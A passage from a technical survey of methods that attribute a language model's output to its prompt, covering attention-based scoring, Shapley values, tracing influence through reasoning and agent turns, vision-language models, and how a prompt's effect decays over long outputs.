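where aₜᵢ is the head's attention weight on token i when it predicts output token t. The score of s is then a weighted sum over all heads:

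score(s) = Σₗₕ θₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(s)

The weights θ show how well each head's attention predicts the effect of removing text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned them from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which took about 64,000 runs. They chose θ to maximize the correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

After that, AT2 can score a new response without any removals. With Llama-3.1-8B, this took less than half the time of a single run, even when AT2 had to recompute the attention weights. It was about as accurate as a ContextCite-style method that used many removals for every response.

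The learned weights matter because heads differ so much. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of a football game and listed the distances of a kicker's three field goals. A head in layer 19 attended to those three numbers in the report, while other heads attended to unrelated words. A plain average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and the method with 256 removals both gave high scores to relevant words.

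AT2 averages attention over the steps and gives each step the same weight, including those that only produce grammar. Learning θ may partly compensate for this. A head that attends to the document only when the model copies a fact contributes little at other steps, so giving that head a high weight also emphasises the steps where it is active. But θ is the same for every response, so AT2 can't raise the weight of an individual step.

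AT2 and ContextCite both help shorten long prompts. On HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers and worked better than using 32 removals per question to select them.

### Methods that score each step first

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, take the opposite approach and score the document separately for each output token. This helps when one sentence contains several facts from different sources. Their method has three parts:

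1. For every token in the document, store a vector for the text that precedes it, together with the token itself.
2. For each output token, compare the text before it with the stored vectors and find the closest matches. The tokens stored with those matches vote on what the output token should be.
3. Give each document token a Shapley value, which is its average contribution to making the vote correct across all possible subsets of the document.

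The method scores a longer span by adding up the values of its tokens. This sum is exact because Shapley values are linear, but it explains the success of the vote, not the log-probability of the output. A document token can receive a positive value only if it is identical to the output token. "Black" could therefore never get positive credit for "noir", although the model would be unlikely to write "noir" without it. The method finds places a word could have been copied from, which may not be the places the model used.

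The results reflect this difference. On a dataset where people marked the source passage for key words in the answers, TokenShapley identified the right passage for Llama-3 in 92.5 percent of cases, while a method that compares the model's internal vectors did so in 83.9 percent of cases. In another test, Xiao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences from news articles and measured how much the log-probability of the summary fell. It fell by 1.01 with TokenShapley, 1.38 with ContextCite using 64 random sets, and 0.88 with ContextCite using 8.

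Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, also start from single steps, but they use the language model's own computation. They apply AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation designed for transformers, to each output token and average the results:

φᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ φᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾

Here φᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the relevance of prompt token i to the logit of the token predicted at step t. The method computes this for up to 100 output tokens and discards the relevance of the output tokens themselves.

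This average differs from a score for the mean log-probability in two ways. First, it explains logits, and scores for logits can rank the prompt tokens differently from scores for log-probabilities. Second, relevance propagation divides up a total, so any relevance that goes to earlier output tokens is missing from the prompt's scores. If the output receives most of the relevance at late steps, those steps contribute less to the prompt's average than early ones.

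For a prompt about vegan recipes, the method gave the highest scores to "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", which seems sensible. But Baniecki and colleagues describe their language-model experiments as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and they didn't test whether removing the highest-scoring tokens changed the output more than removing other tokens did.

### How redundant tokens hide each other

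Adding up the scores of the individual steps can't recover an influence that those scores miss. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". The model can often infer "doctor" or "patient" from the other, so removing one of them changes little, and "his" may get the highest score.

The table shows how this could look, with invented numbers for the log-probability of the original story.

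| Removed | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| his | 0.5 |
| doctor | 0.4 |
| patient | 0.3 |
| doctor and patient | 6.0 |

Occlusion gives "doctor" and "patient" a combined score of 0.7, although removing both words has an effect of 6.0. Adding up occlusion scores over all the words of the story gives the same 0.7, by the summation identity.

Shapley values capture the joint effect. The value of "doctor" is the average effect of removing it when "patient" is present (0.4) and when "patient" is absent (6.0 − 0.3 = 5.7), which is 3.05. The value of "patient" is 2.95, so the two add up to 6.0. A linear model fitted to all four combinations of the two words by ordinary least squares gives the same scores. ContextCite can therefore also credit sentences that repeat each other, although LASSO may shrink that credit.

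Removing half of a document at random may leave text that is very different from the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore limit how many pieces their version of LIME removes at once. This keeps the text closer to the original, but the method can miss redundancy if a fact appears more times than that limit.

XPrompt searches directly for a set of k prompt tokens whose joint removal makes the original output least probable. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method works as follows:

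1. Use one gradient computation to estimate the importance of every prompt token.
2. Mask the k tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Swap one masked token for an unmasked one, choosing both at random with probabilities based on the gradients.
4. Keep the swap if it makes the original output less probable, and repeat.

Chang and colleagues tested the method with k = 3 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows the original output's probability after masking divided by its probability before. Lower values mean the masked tokens mattered more.

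| Method | General instructions | News | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.842 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.726 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| Captum, one token at a time | 0.602 | 0.910 | 0.760 |
| XPrompt | 0.549 | 0.604 | 0.710 |

XPrompt has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for tokens that lower exactly this probability. Chang and colleagues therefore also had the model write a new output from the masked prompt and compared its meaning with the original. On the news prompts, the similarity was 0.841 with XPrompt and 0.900 with Captum, so masking XPrompt's tokens changed the meaning more. With another model, Vicuna-7B, the scores were nearly equal (0.772 and 0.775). XPrompt took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for Captum.

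This search returns a set of tokens, without a score for each. The user must also choose k in advance. If three words repeat the same information and k is 2, masking any two of them may have little effect.

Baniecki and colleagues instead measure how much the presence of one token changes the score of another. In a prompt about a chest scan, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but the presence of "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". A single list of scores would not show this kind of relationship.

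Even removing "doctor" and "patient" together can understate their influence, because the fixed story soon supplies both words itself.

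## Tracing influence through the model's own output

Direct scores miss indirect influence. In "Le chien est noir", the prompt word "French" scores only 0.1 for "noir", although it determined the language of the earlier words. Adding up the scores from each step only partly fixes this. A sum over the whole sentence includes the 4.5 that "French" scores for "Le", but counts it as an effect on that word alone, although every later word depends on "Le". If the user wants to explain only the end of a long answer, the sum leaves out the early steps.

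Written reasoning makes the gap larger. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several linked items in a long text, then used AttnLRP to score each token's influence on its correct answers. When the model reasoned before answering, the reasoning tokens took about 80 percent of the total score, and over 90 percent when the reasoning was long. Among the prompt tokens known to hold the key information, the share ranked in the top 10 percent fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent. This ranking included only prompt tokens, so their order relative to one another had become worse.

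### From direct scores to traced scores

Walker and Ewetz address this problem with a method called CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It treats the attribution table as a graph in which tokens pass influence on to later tokens:

1. For each output token, score all earlier tokens, including the model's own. Any attribution method will do.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
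3. Divide each row by its total, so that it sums to 1.
4. Follow every path from a prompt token to the output token of interest, multiply the scores along each path, and add up the results.

A small example shows what this changes. The prompt has two tokens, A and B, and the model writes three, y₁, y₂ and y₃. After step 3, the table looks like this:

| Predicted token | A | B | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
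| y₁ | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | – |
| y₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |
| y₃ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Judging by the direct scores for y₃, B matters a little and A not at all. But y₃ draws half its score from y₂, which depends mostly on y₁, which in turn depends mostly on A. To trace this, start with the earliest output token. Only prompt tokens come before y₁, so its scores stay at 0.7 and 0.3. For y₂, the traced scores are

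A: 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.66

B: 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.34

and for y₃ they are

A: 0 + 0.3 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.66 = 0.54

B: 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.34 = 0.46

So A matters more for y₃ than B does, despite its direct score of zero. Listing the paths from A to y₃ gives the same number:

| Path | Product |
|---|---|
| A → y₁ → y₃ | 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 |
| A → y₂ → y₃ | 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 |
| A → y₁ → y₂ → y₃ | 0.7 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.28 |
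| Total | 0.54 |

For a long output, matrix algebra does the counting. Write **A** for the scaled table as a square matrix, with empty rows for the prompt tokens, and **I** for the identity matrix. The entries of **A** are the direct links, those of **A**² add up all paths with two links, and so on. The total influence is therefore

**Y** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = **A**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹

The series ends because influence runs only forwards, so no path has more links than there are output tokens. To explain several output tokens together, CAGE adds up their rows of **Y**. For y₂ and y₃, the sums are 1.20 for A and 0.80 for B.

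Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single token t:

traced row of t = **A**ₜ + Σᵢ **A**ₜᵢ · **A**ᵢ

where the sum runs over the tokens before t. It counts all paths only if the rows **A**ᵢ on the right are already traced rows. With the original rows, it gives 0.26 for A and 0.34 for B, which puts them in the wrong order. The missing 0.40 belongs to the paths that pass through both y₁ and y₂. The matrix formula avoids this mistake.

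Filling in the table one output token at a time is slow. According to Pan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients can take more than ten hours for an output of 5,000 tokens. Walker and Ewetz therefore work with whole sentences, either blanking out one sentence at a time or averaging the token scores for each pair of sentences.

Pan and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called FlashTrace, which treats the whole answer as one target. An attention head adds αᵢⱼvⱼ to position i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is its value vector after the head's output projection. The contribution of token j to a span S is therefore

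Σᵢ∈S αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ · Σᵢ∈S αᵢⱼ

so the software can add up the attention weights first and handle each vⱼ only once. FlashTrace then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a new target and repeats the calculation. It ran more than 130 times as fast as existing methods. But it takes only a few of these backward steps, or hops, whereas CAGE adds up paths of every length. In the example, stopping after two hops would give the incomplete scores of 0.26 and 0.34.

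### Testing the traced scores

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct sums on school maths problems. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." among the sentences of each problem, let the model solve it in its own words, and used each method to explain the last sentence of the solution. A good explanation should give credit to all the original sentences and none to the inserted ones. They measured coverage, the fraction of original sentences that receive a roughly equal share of the score, meaning between 0.5/n and 1.5/n for n original sentences.

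In each cell, the left number is the coverage of the direct sum and the right number that of CAGE.

| Base method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.406 → 0.399 |
| Occlusion, change in KL divergence | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.368 → 0.456 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
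| ReAGent | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.196 → 0.458 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Occlusion, change in log-probability | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |

CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. It did very slightly worse in the other three, which all involved gradients: Integrated Gradients on both 8-billion-parameter models, and Integrated Gradients combined with attention on Qwen 3 8B. The gains were largest for ordinary occlusion and ReAGent.

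However, a method can get high coverage just by scoring sentences evenly. In a problem with three original sentences and two inserted ones, a method that gave all five the same score would assign each a share of 0.2, which is inside the accepted range of 0.17 to 0.5. Its coverage would be a perfect 1, even though it hadn't distinguished relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. Tracing blends several rows of the table, which tends to make scores more even, and this may account for part of the gain.

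Deletion tests are less open to this objection because they depend on the ranking. Walker and Ewetz blanked out the prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring one, and tracked the probability of the original output. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Besides the maths problems, they used MorehopQA, whose questions require several facts and some reasoning, and a task in which the response lists three of nine Wikipedia claims. The table shows the areas for Qwen 3 8B, again with the direct sum on the left.

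| Base method | MorehopQA | Wikipedia claims | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.223 → 0.218 |
| Occlusion, change in KL divergence | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.202 → 0.149 |
| Occlusion, change in log-probability | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

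Counting a second measure, which also compares the size of the scores with the fall in probability, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across the four models. Its advantage ranged from almost nothing to about a third. The test rescores a fixed text, so it can detect an effect on the reasoning only if the reasoning is part of the text whose probability it measures.

The Wikipedia task shows how tracing can change the meaning of a score. In one example, the response repeated claims 2, 3 and 5, and the user wanted to explain the last two. Direct scoring credited claims 3 and 5, while CAGE also credited claim 2. Walker and Ewetz attribute this to the model keeping track of what it has already listed. Crediting claim 2 is useful for explaining why the model chose the last two claims, but it would be an error when looking for their source.

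### What tracing assumes

**No negative influence.** CAGE discards evidence that a token made a prediction less likely. In the translation example, "black" scores −0.6 for "est", which CAGE would set to zero. Negative scores cause problems when multiplied along a path, because two of them make a positive score and the sign keeps changing along long chains. Walker and Ewetz found that without clipping and scaling, some values grew very large and others cancelled out.

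They also measured how much scaling and clipping matter on 100 MorehopQA questions, using the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. With occlusion on Qwen 3 8B, the area was 0.186 for standard CAGE, 0.212 without scaling, 0.214 without scaling or clipping, and 0.241 for the direct sum. With attention times Integrated Gradients, clipping without scaling did slightly better than standard CAGE (0.346 versus 0.351). With occlusion on the larger Qwen 3 14B, tracing beat the direct sum only with scaling. The area was 0.179 for the direct sum, 0.183 for tracing without scaling and 0.139 for tracing with it.

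**Linear propagation.** CAGE assumes that an output token or sentence passes on its influences in fixed proportions, regardless of which part a later step uses. Suppose the model writes "Mia has 5 apples and Tom has 3", and two prompt sentences, one about Mia and one about Tom, each get half the credit for it. If the next step uses only Mia's number, CAGE still gives half the credit to the prompt sentence about Tom. Tracing single tokens reduces this problem because "5" and "3" then have separate influence scores, but it takes much more computation. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction rather than a direct reading of the model's internal computation.

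The prompt's traced scores sum to 1 for every output token, as they do for y₃ (0.54 + 0.46). All of the first output token's credit goes to the prompt, because nothing else comes before it. Each later token's credit also totals 1 and is split between the prompt and earlier output tokens, whose own credit already traces back entirely to the prompt.

CAGE can show which prompt tokens mattered, but not how much the prompt as a whole mattered. If blanking out A and B lowered the log-probability of y₁ by only 0.007 and 0.003, the scaled row would still be 0.7 and 0.3, even though the model had practically ignored the prompt. The table also has no column for what the model learned in training, so a poem it recites from memory appears to come entirely from the request.

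Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid both the clipping and the fixed total. They replace all the context tokens they want to explain with end-of-sequence tokens and rescore the original response, including its reasoning. Write ΔF for the resulting fall in log-probability. DeltaTrace divides this number among the tokens so that

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = ΔF

Scores can be positive or negative. The method compares both runs inside the network and uses secant slopes where ordinary gradients use tangents:

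slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Here a is a value that enters an operation, h is the result, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the run with the tokens masked and the original run. For the function that rises and then stays flat, this gives the full change of 1, as Integrated Gradients does. Products still require a convention for dividing the joint effect of their factors. DeltaTrace divides it equally, so its scores for x₁x₂x₃ depend on the order of multiplication, as do those from relevance propagation.

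When the target is the full response, DeltaTrace credits prompt tokens for their direct effect on each reasoning step. This makes some tracing through the output unnecessary, and DeltaTrace doesn't do any. In deletion tests with Qwen3-8B, it had the smallest area of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On maths problems, its area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better on all three tasks that asked for the values of several keys. The test somewhat favours DeltaTrace, because it masks tokens the way DeltaTrace does and measures the same log-probability that DeltaTrace divides up.

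A second result challenges tracing more seriously. On tasks where the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens and kept the preceding text fixed. DeltaTrace's direct scores found 87.8 percent of the relevant tokens, while FlashTrace found 76.6 percent with three hops. A model can evidently still use the prompt directly after writing out its reasoning, and an accurate direct method may then find the source without tracing.

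### Tracing an agent's work from turn to turn

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools, such as a database search. It alternates between reading and writing, because each tool result is new input that arrives after the model has produced output. An answer may depend indirectly, through several searches and summaries, on something the user typed twenty turns earlier.

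Methods for tracing a single answer don't transfer directly. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes FlowTracer, which finds routes from prompt to answer in a graph of attention weights. But FlowTracer needs a clearly located answer and doesn't yet handle records of tool calls.

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, trace such records one turn at a time:

1. Score every sentence in the earlier turns for the passage to explain. Give each turn the score of its best sentence and keep the three best turns.
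2. If a turn came from the user or the operator, stop there.
3. If the model wrote it, explain the full text of that turn in the same way.
4. If it is a tool result, go to the turn in which the model called the tool and continue from there.
5. At the end, drop every link that scores less than 85 percent of the strongest link from the same turn.

Tool results need the special rule because the model didn't write them. A row of scores for a search result would show only how predictable its words were, much like the rows for the prompt. The call that produced the result is known, so Tokengeist links the two with a fixed score of 1. It can then look for the source of the call's search terms.

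In one conversation, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single pass of attribution gives the highest score to the turn just before, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traces the statement back to an earlier turn where the agent decided that the customer was eligible, then to the customer's health reason and a booking record with an insurance field, and finally to the user ID that the agent needed to look up the booking.

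The single pass gives the original source a low score because the model had already incorporated its content into an intermediate turn and didn't need to attend to the source again. Tang and colleagues call this failure "provenance collapse".

They tested the method on 3,592 passages from two collections of tool-using conversations, ConFETTI and TauBench. Source recall is the share of original sources a method finds. With attention averaged over all layers and heads, source recall ranged from 11 to 38 percent for a single pass and from 82 to 94 percent for Tokengeist, depending on the model and collection. The table gives averages over the four models. Edge F1 combines the share of correct links the method found with the share of its links that were correct.

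| Measure | Collection | Single pass | Single pass with tool rule | Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source recall | ConFETTI | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| Source recall | TauBench | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Edge F1 | ConFETTI | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| Edge F1 | TauBench | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 |

The tool rule alone hardly improves source recall on TauBench, where the chains are longer, so most of the gain there comes from repeating the attribution. But high recall is easier to reach than it sounds, because Tokengeist's graphs for TauBench contained on average about 18 of a conversation's roughly 27 turns. Edge F1 is a better measure of the improvement because it penalises superfluous links, and it rose from 18.8 to 52.5.

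Distance could also explain why a single pass fails, since models tend to use distant text less. Tang and colleagues therefore compared sources at similar distances. Among ConFETTI sources five to nine turns back, the single pass found 40 percent of those one link from the passage, 21 percent of those two or three links away, and 8 percent of those farther along the chain. Distance had a separate effect, but Tokengeist found at least 87 percent of the ConFETTI sources at every distance and chain length.

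Tracing can also help find the source of a mistake. In another conversation, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway. The trace should lead to the original request, which the agent followed, not the correction it ignored. For passages with errors like this, Tokengeist's F1 for finding the turn that led to the error was 40 to 50 points higher than that of a single pass with averaged attention or AT2.

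#### How the reference answers were made

All these numbers depend on reference graphs that language models drew. GPT-5.4 chose the passages to explain, and then four GPT models independently marked which earlier turns each passage depended on. An automatic check found formal defects, such as misquoted text or a link to a later turn, in 18.9 percent of GPT-5.4's graphs. For most passages, the final graph passed this check and linked the passage to exactly the same turns as at least one other model's graph did. For 52 difficult cases, one of the researchers chose the graph without knowing which model had drawn it.

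Three of the researchers also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's original graphs and accepted 95, some with minor issues. That is reassuring, but the annotators were all models from one family and may make the same mistakes. Their instructions contained the tool rule, so Tokengeist gets the links from tool results to tool calls right by design. This probably explains why the rule raises edge F1 more than source recall on TauBench.

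The graphs record where a careful reader would say the information in a passage came from, not what happened inside the model. A method that compares only the meaning of sentences, without looking inside the model, reached 76.5 percent source recall on TauBench when it used Tokengeist's procedure. In the main TauBench test, GPT-4.1 had written the agent's turns, while the attention weights came from smaller open models that processed the transcript afterwards. Tracing kept its advantage when it was applied to turns the open models had written themselves. With Llama-3.1-8B, tracing raised source recall on TauBench from 31.3 to 89.3 percent, although this test covered only passages whose chain of sources survived the rewriting.

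### Tracing an answer back to an image

A vision-language model processes an image as a series of tokens, each for a small patch, alongside the text. If it describes the image before answering, the answer can depend mostly on the description and very little on the patches directly. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the answer depends on an officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th among 176 patches. Following the strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd, because most of the credit came from many weak paths through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

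Their method, VTRACE, builds a table of direct scores from attention weights and value vectors. To highlight what is specific to a patch, it first subtracts the average value vector of all patches, and it does the same for the words of the prompt. It then adds up the paths with

**R** = (**I** − γ**W**)⁻¹ − **I**

where **W** is the table and γ controls how much long paths count. With γ = 1, which worked best, this is the same calculation as in CAGE, since **A**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹ = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ − **I**. But VTRACE divides the whole table by its largest entry and doesn't scale each row to 1.

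That leaves the balance between image and text undetermined, and text tokens tend to get higher scores. VTRACE sets the balance by experiment. It masks the image, the text and both together, and measures how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls each time. Suppose it falls by 20, 30 and 60. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 10, and the Shapley value splits this surplus equally:

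image: ½ · (20 + 60 − 30) = 25

text: ½ · (30 + 60 − 20) = 35

VTRACE then rescales the patch scores so that the image has 25/60, or 42 percent, of the prompt's total. Unlike the totals in CAGE, this share reflects a measured effect, but it leaves out any change in the reasoning because the response stays fixed.

On six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE beat all seven comparison methods in both deletion and insertion tests. Insertion tests restore tokens to a masked input and measure how quickly the response recovers. The table shows the effect of leaving out each part of VTRACE when ranking image and text tokens together.

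| Version | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without balancing image and text | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Most of the image's credit came through indirect paths. Before any balancing, the image received 0.7 percent of the answer's credit through direct links, 6.2 percent through paths of up to eight links, and 8.5 percent through all paths. A method that follows only a few links would therefore miss much of the image's contribution.

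These paths run through the written reasoning, so tracing works best when the text mentions the relevant parts of the image. Yuan and colleagues found that VTRACE can miss important image regions that the reasoning doesn't clearly reflect.

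## How the prompt's influence changes as the output grows

A model predicts the first word of its answer from the prompt alone. By the 500th word, most of the nearby text is the model's own output. The prompt usually affects each new prediction less as the output grows, but it can still determine what the whole text looks like. A measure of the prompt's effect on individual predictions may therefore show less reliance than a measure of its effect on the whole text.

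### Three measures of reliance

Suppose a user writes "Answer in French. What is a black hole?" and the model has written 200 French words. A developer could measure how much the next word relies on the prompt in three ways:

- Attribution share: add up the absolute scores of the prompt tokens for this step and divide by the total for all earlier tokens.
- Rescoring effect: change the prompt, keep the 200 words, and compare the model's predictions for the next word.
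- Regeneration effect: change the prompt, let the model write a new answer, and compare the texts.

With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| Measure | Text before the next word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution share | original prompt, 200 French words | the prompt has 3% of the total score |
| Rescoring effect | "Answer in English", the same 200 French words | the next word's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.58 |
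| Regeneration effect | "Answer in English", new output | no French words at all |

The attribution share and the rescoring effect measure direct influence, which is small because 200 French words make another French word likely under either instruction. The regeneration effect is total because it includes indirect influence, and the 200 words were in French only because of the prompt. Concluding from the 3 percent that the prompt did not matter would be the self-attribution fallacy.

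The attribution share can also fall while the rescoring effect stays the same. Suppose "black" has an occlusion score of 3.4 at both an early and a late step. If the output tokens' scores total 3.4 at the early step and 30.6 at the late one, the share of "black" falls from 50 to 10 percent, even though blanking it out reduces the log-probability by the same amount at both steps.

Regeneration is harder to measure because a model that samples its words writes different answers even to the same prompt. A fair comparison needs many outputs per prompt.

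### Dilution

Attention weights sum to one, so every new output token competes with the prompt for attention. If a head spreads its attention evenly over P prompt tokens and t output tokens, the prompt's share is

P / (P + t)

For a prompt of 50 tokens, the share falls from 50 percent at t = 50 to 20 percent at t = 200 and 10 percent at t = 450. This effect is called dilution.

Attention heads can favour the prompt, but a fixed preference only delays the decline in the prompt's share of attention. If each of P prompt tokens gets w times the weight of each of t output tokens, the prompt's share is wP / (wP + t). With P = 50 and w = 10, that share is still 53 percent at t = 450 and falls to 10 percent only at t = 4,500.

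Dilution can be much slower in heads that look up a particular name or number than in heads that spread their attention widely. Softmax turns a difference of 10 between two attention scores into a weight ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A single prompt token with that advantage over each of 1,000 other tokens would still get about 96 percent of the attention.

### Two prompts followed by the same text

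Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's effect fades inside the network. (The title refers to a result in physics, by which a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it.) The experiment has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts, such as "It was raining in Paris today" and "It was snowing in Paris today", each with the same ending.
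2. Add the same human-written Wikipedia passage to both.
3. Run the model on both texts and subtract the internal vectors at matching positions in the passage.
4. Repeat this with several passages and keep the part of the difference that they have in common.

The passage is identical in both runs, so any difference between the vectors must come from the prompt. It is a form of rescoring, but it compares internal vectors instead of probabilities. Xiang found that the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to

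t^−α

where t is the distance from the end of the prompt. A larger α means a faster decline, and α = 1 is the rate at which the prompt's share of uniform attention eventually falls.

The main experiment used 400 pairs of prompts and passages of up to 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for the Qwen models. The table shows the average α.

| Model | Layer 1 | Middle layer | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
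| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

In the deeper layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 after training and 0.2 to 0.5 before it, so training makes the prompt's effect fade faster. With α = 0.66, the difference at 1,024 tokens is about a sixteenth of its size at 16 tokens, compared with between a fifth and a quarter when α = 0.36.

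In Pythia-160m, most of this change happened between training steps 128 and 512, when the model had processed roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens. The first token received almost no attention at that point, so attention sinks can't have started the faster decline.

A bigger change to the prompt produces a bigger difference at the start, but the difference fades at about the same rate. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 when the two prompts differed by one word and 0.70 when they were unrelated sentences. The difference faded more slowly for paraphrases, with an α of 0.59.

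The passage mattered more. When Xiang shuffled its sentences, α for one-word changes fell from 0.60 to 0.48 in the last measured layer of trained Pythia-1b. Coherent text may give the deeper layers more useful recent material to attend to, so that they attend less to the prompt, but Xiang didn't test this explanation.

The passages were unrelated to the prompts, so the experiment measures how the prompt's effect fades when the model has no reason to use the prompt. The effect could fade differently in a summary that regularly uses names from the source document. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the ones in this experiment had no instruction tuning.

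### How information passes through later tokens

A position in the passage can get information about the prompt by attending to the prompt directly or to an earlier passage token whose vector already contains some of that information. Xiang calls the second path relay. For example, the vector of the tenth word may reflect "raining" from the prompt, and the 500th word can get that information by attending to the tenth.

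A rescoring test includes the effect of relay, because the passage has the same words in both runs and only the model's vectors for those words differ. For the same reason, relay does not count as indirect influence.

In untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73 to 97 percent of the squared difference at the far end of the passage in all layers after the first. In the last measured layer, relay hardly faded, with an α of 0.01, whereas attention to the prompt itself faded with an α of 0.68. This explains why the overall decline is slow in untrained networks.

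Training weakens relay. At step 512, its α was between 0.38 and 0.52 in the layers after the first. In the fully trained model, relay and attention to the prompt partly cancel each other, so the size of each no longer means much on its own. Attention weights predicted the decline in the prompt's influence poorly, because attention sinks inside the prompt had large weights but carried no information specific to that prompt.

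### The theorem and its limits

Xiang also proves that, with a fixed continuation, the prompt's effect must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t. For a model with L layers and two prompts of at most P tokens, the difference δ between the final vectors satisfies

δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model's weights but not on P or t.

The main idea is simple. In the first layer, only the prompt differs between the runs, and its share of the attention is at most proportional to P/t. In the second layer, a position can also average the differences at all earlier positions, which adds a term proportional to

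(1/t) · Σⱼ P/j ≈ P · ln t / t

where j runs from 1 to t. Each further layer can relay information once more, which adds at most another factor of ln t. In a simplified model with uniform attention, the difference really does fall this slowly, so no proof could remove these factors for all models.

The theorem requires softmax attention over all earlier tokens and a normalisation step at the start of each block. Normalisation gives the vectors a fixed length, which limits how strongly a head can prefer one token over another. The proof also assumes that vectors never get too close to zero before normalisation. Xiang checked this on sample texts, where it held with a small margin in the first block of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but didn't prove it for all texts. The theorem doesn't cover models with recurrent or sliding-window layers, including hybrids such as Kimi K3.

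For trained networks, the constant is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound is informative only when t is far greater than P · e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that one position assigns before softmax. The median gap was about 2 in untrained Pythia-160m. In the trained model, it was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 and larger in deeper layers. For a 26-token prompt and a gap of 17, P · e^Δ is about 630 million tokens. The theorem therefore describes what happens at very large t and doesn't predict the measured values of 0.55 to 0.7.

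In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decline slowed between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and α fell to between 0.23 and 0.57 depending on the layer. The cause is unclear, but Xiang ruled out a statistical bias, an attention sink that differed between the prompts, and the structure of the passages. In the first layer, attention to the prompt followed 1/t on average but swung about 30 percent above and below it as the distance grew, which may be due to how the model encodes positions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the decline slowed in layers 3 to 27 but not in the first two, so swings in the first layer probably don't explain every case.

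### What happens when dilution is cancelled

To test whether dilution causes the decline, Xiang multiplied the weight of each prompt token except the first by

(P + t) / P

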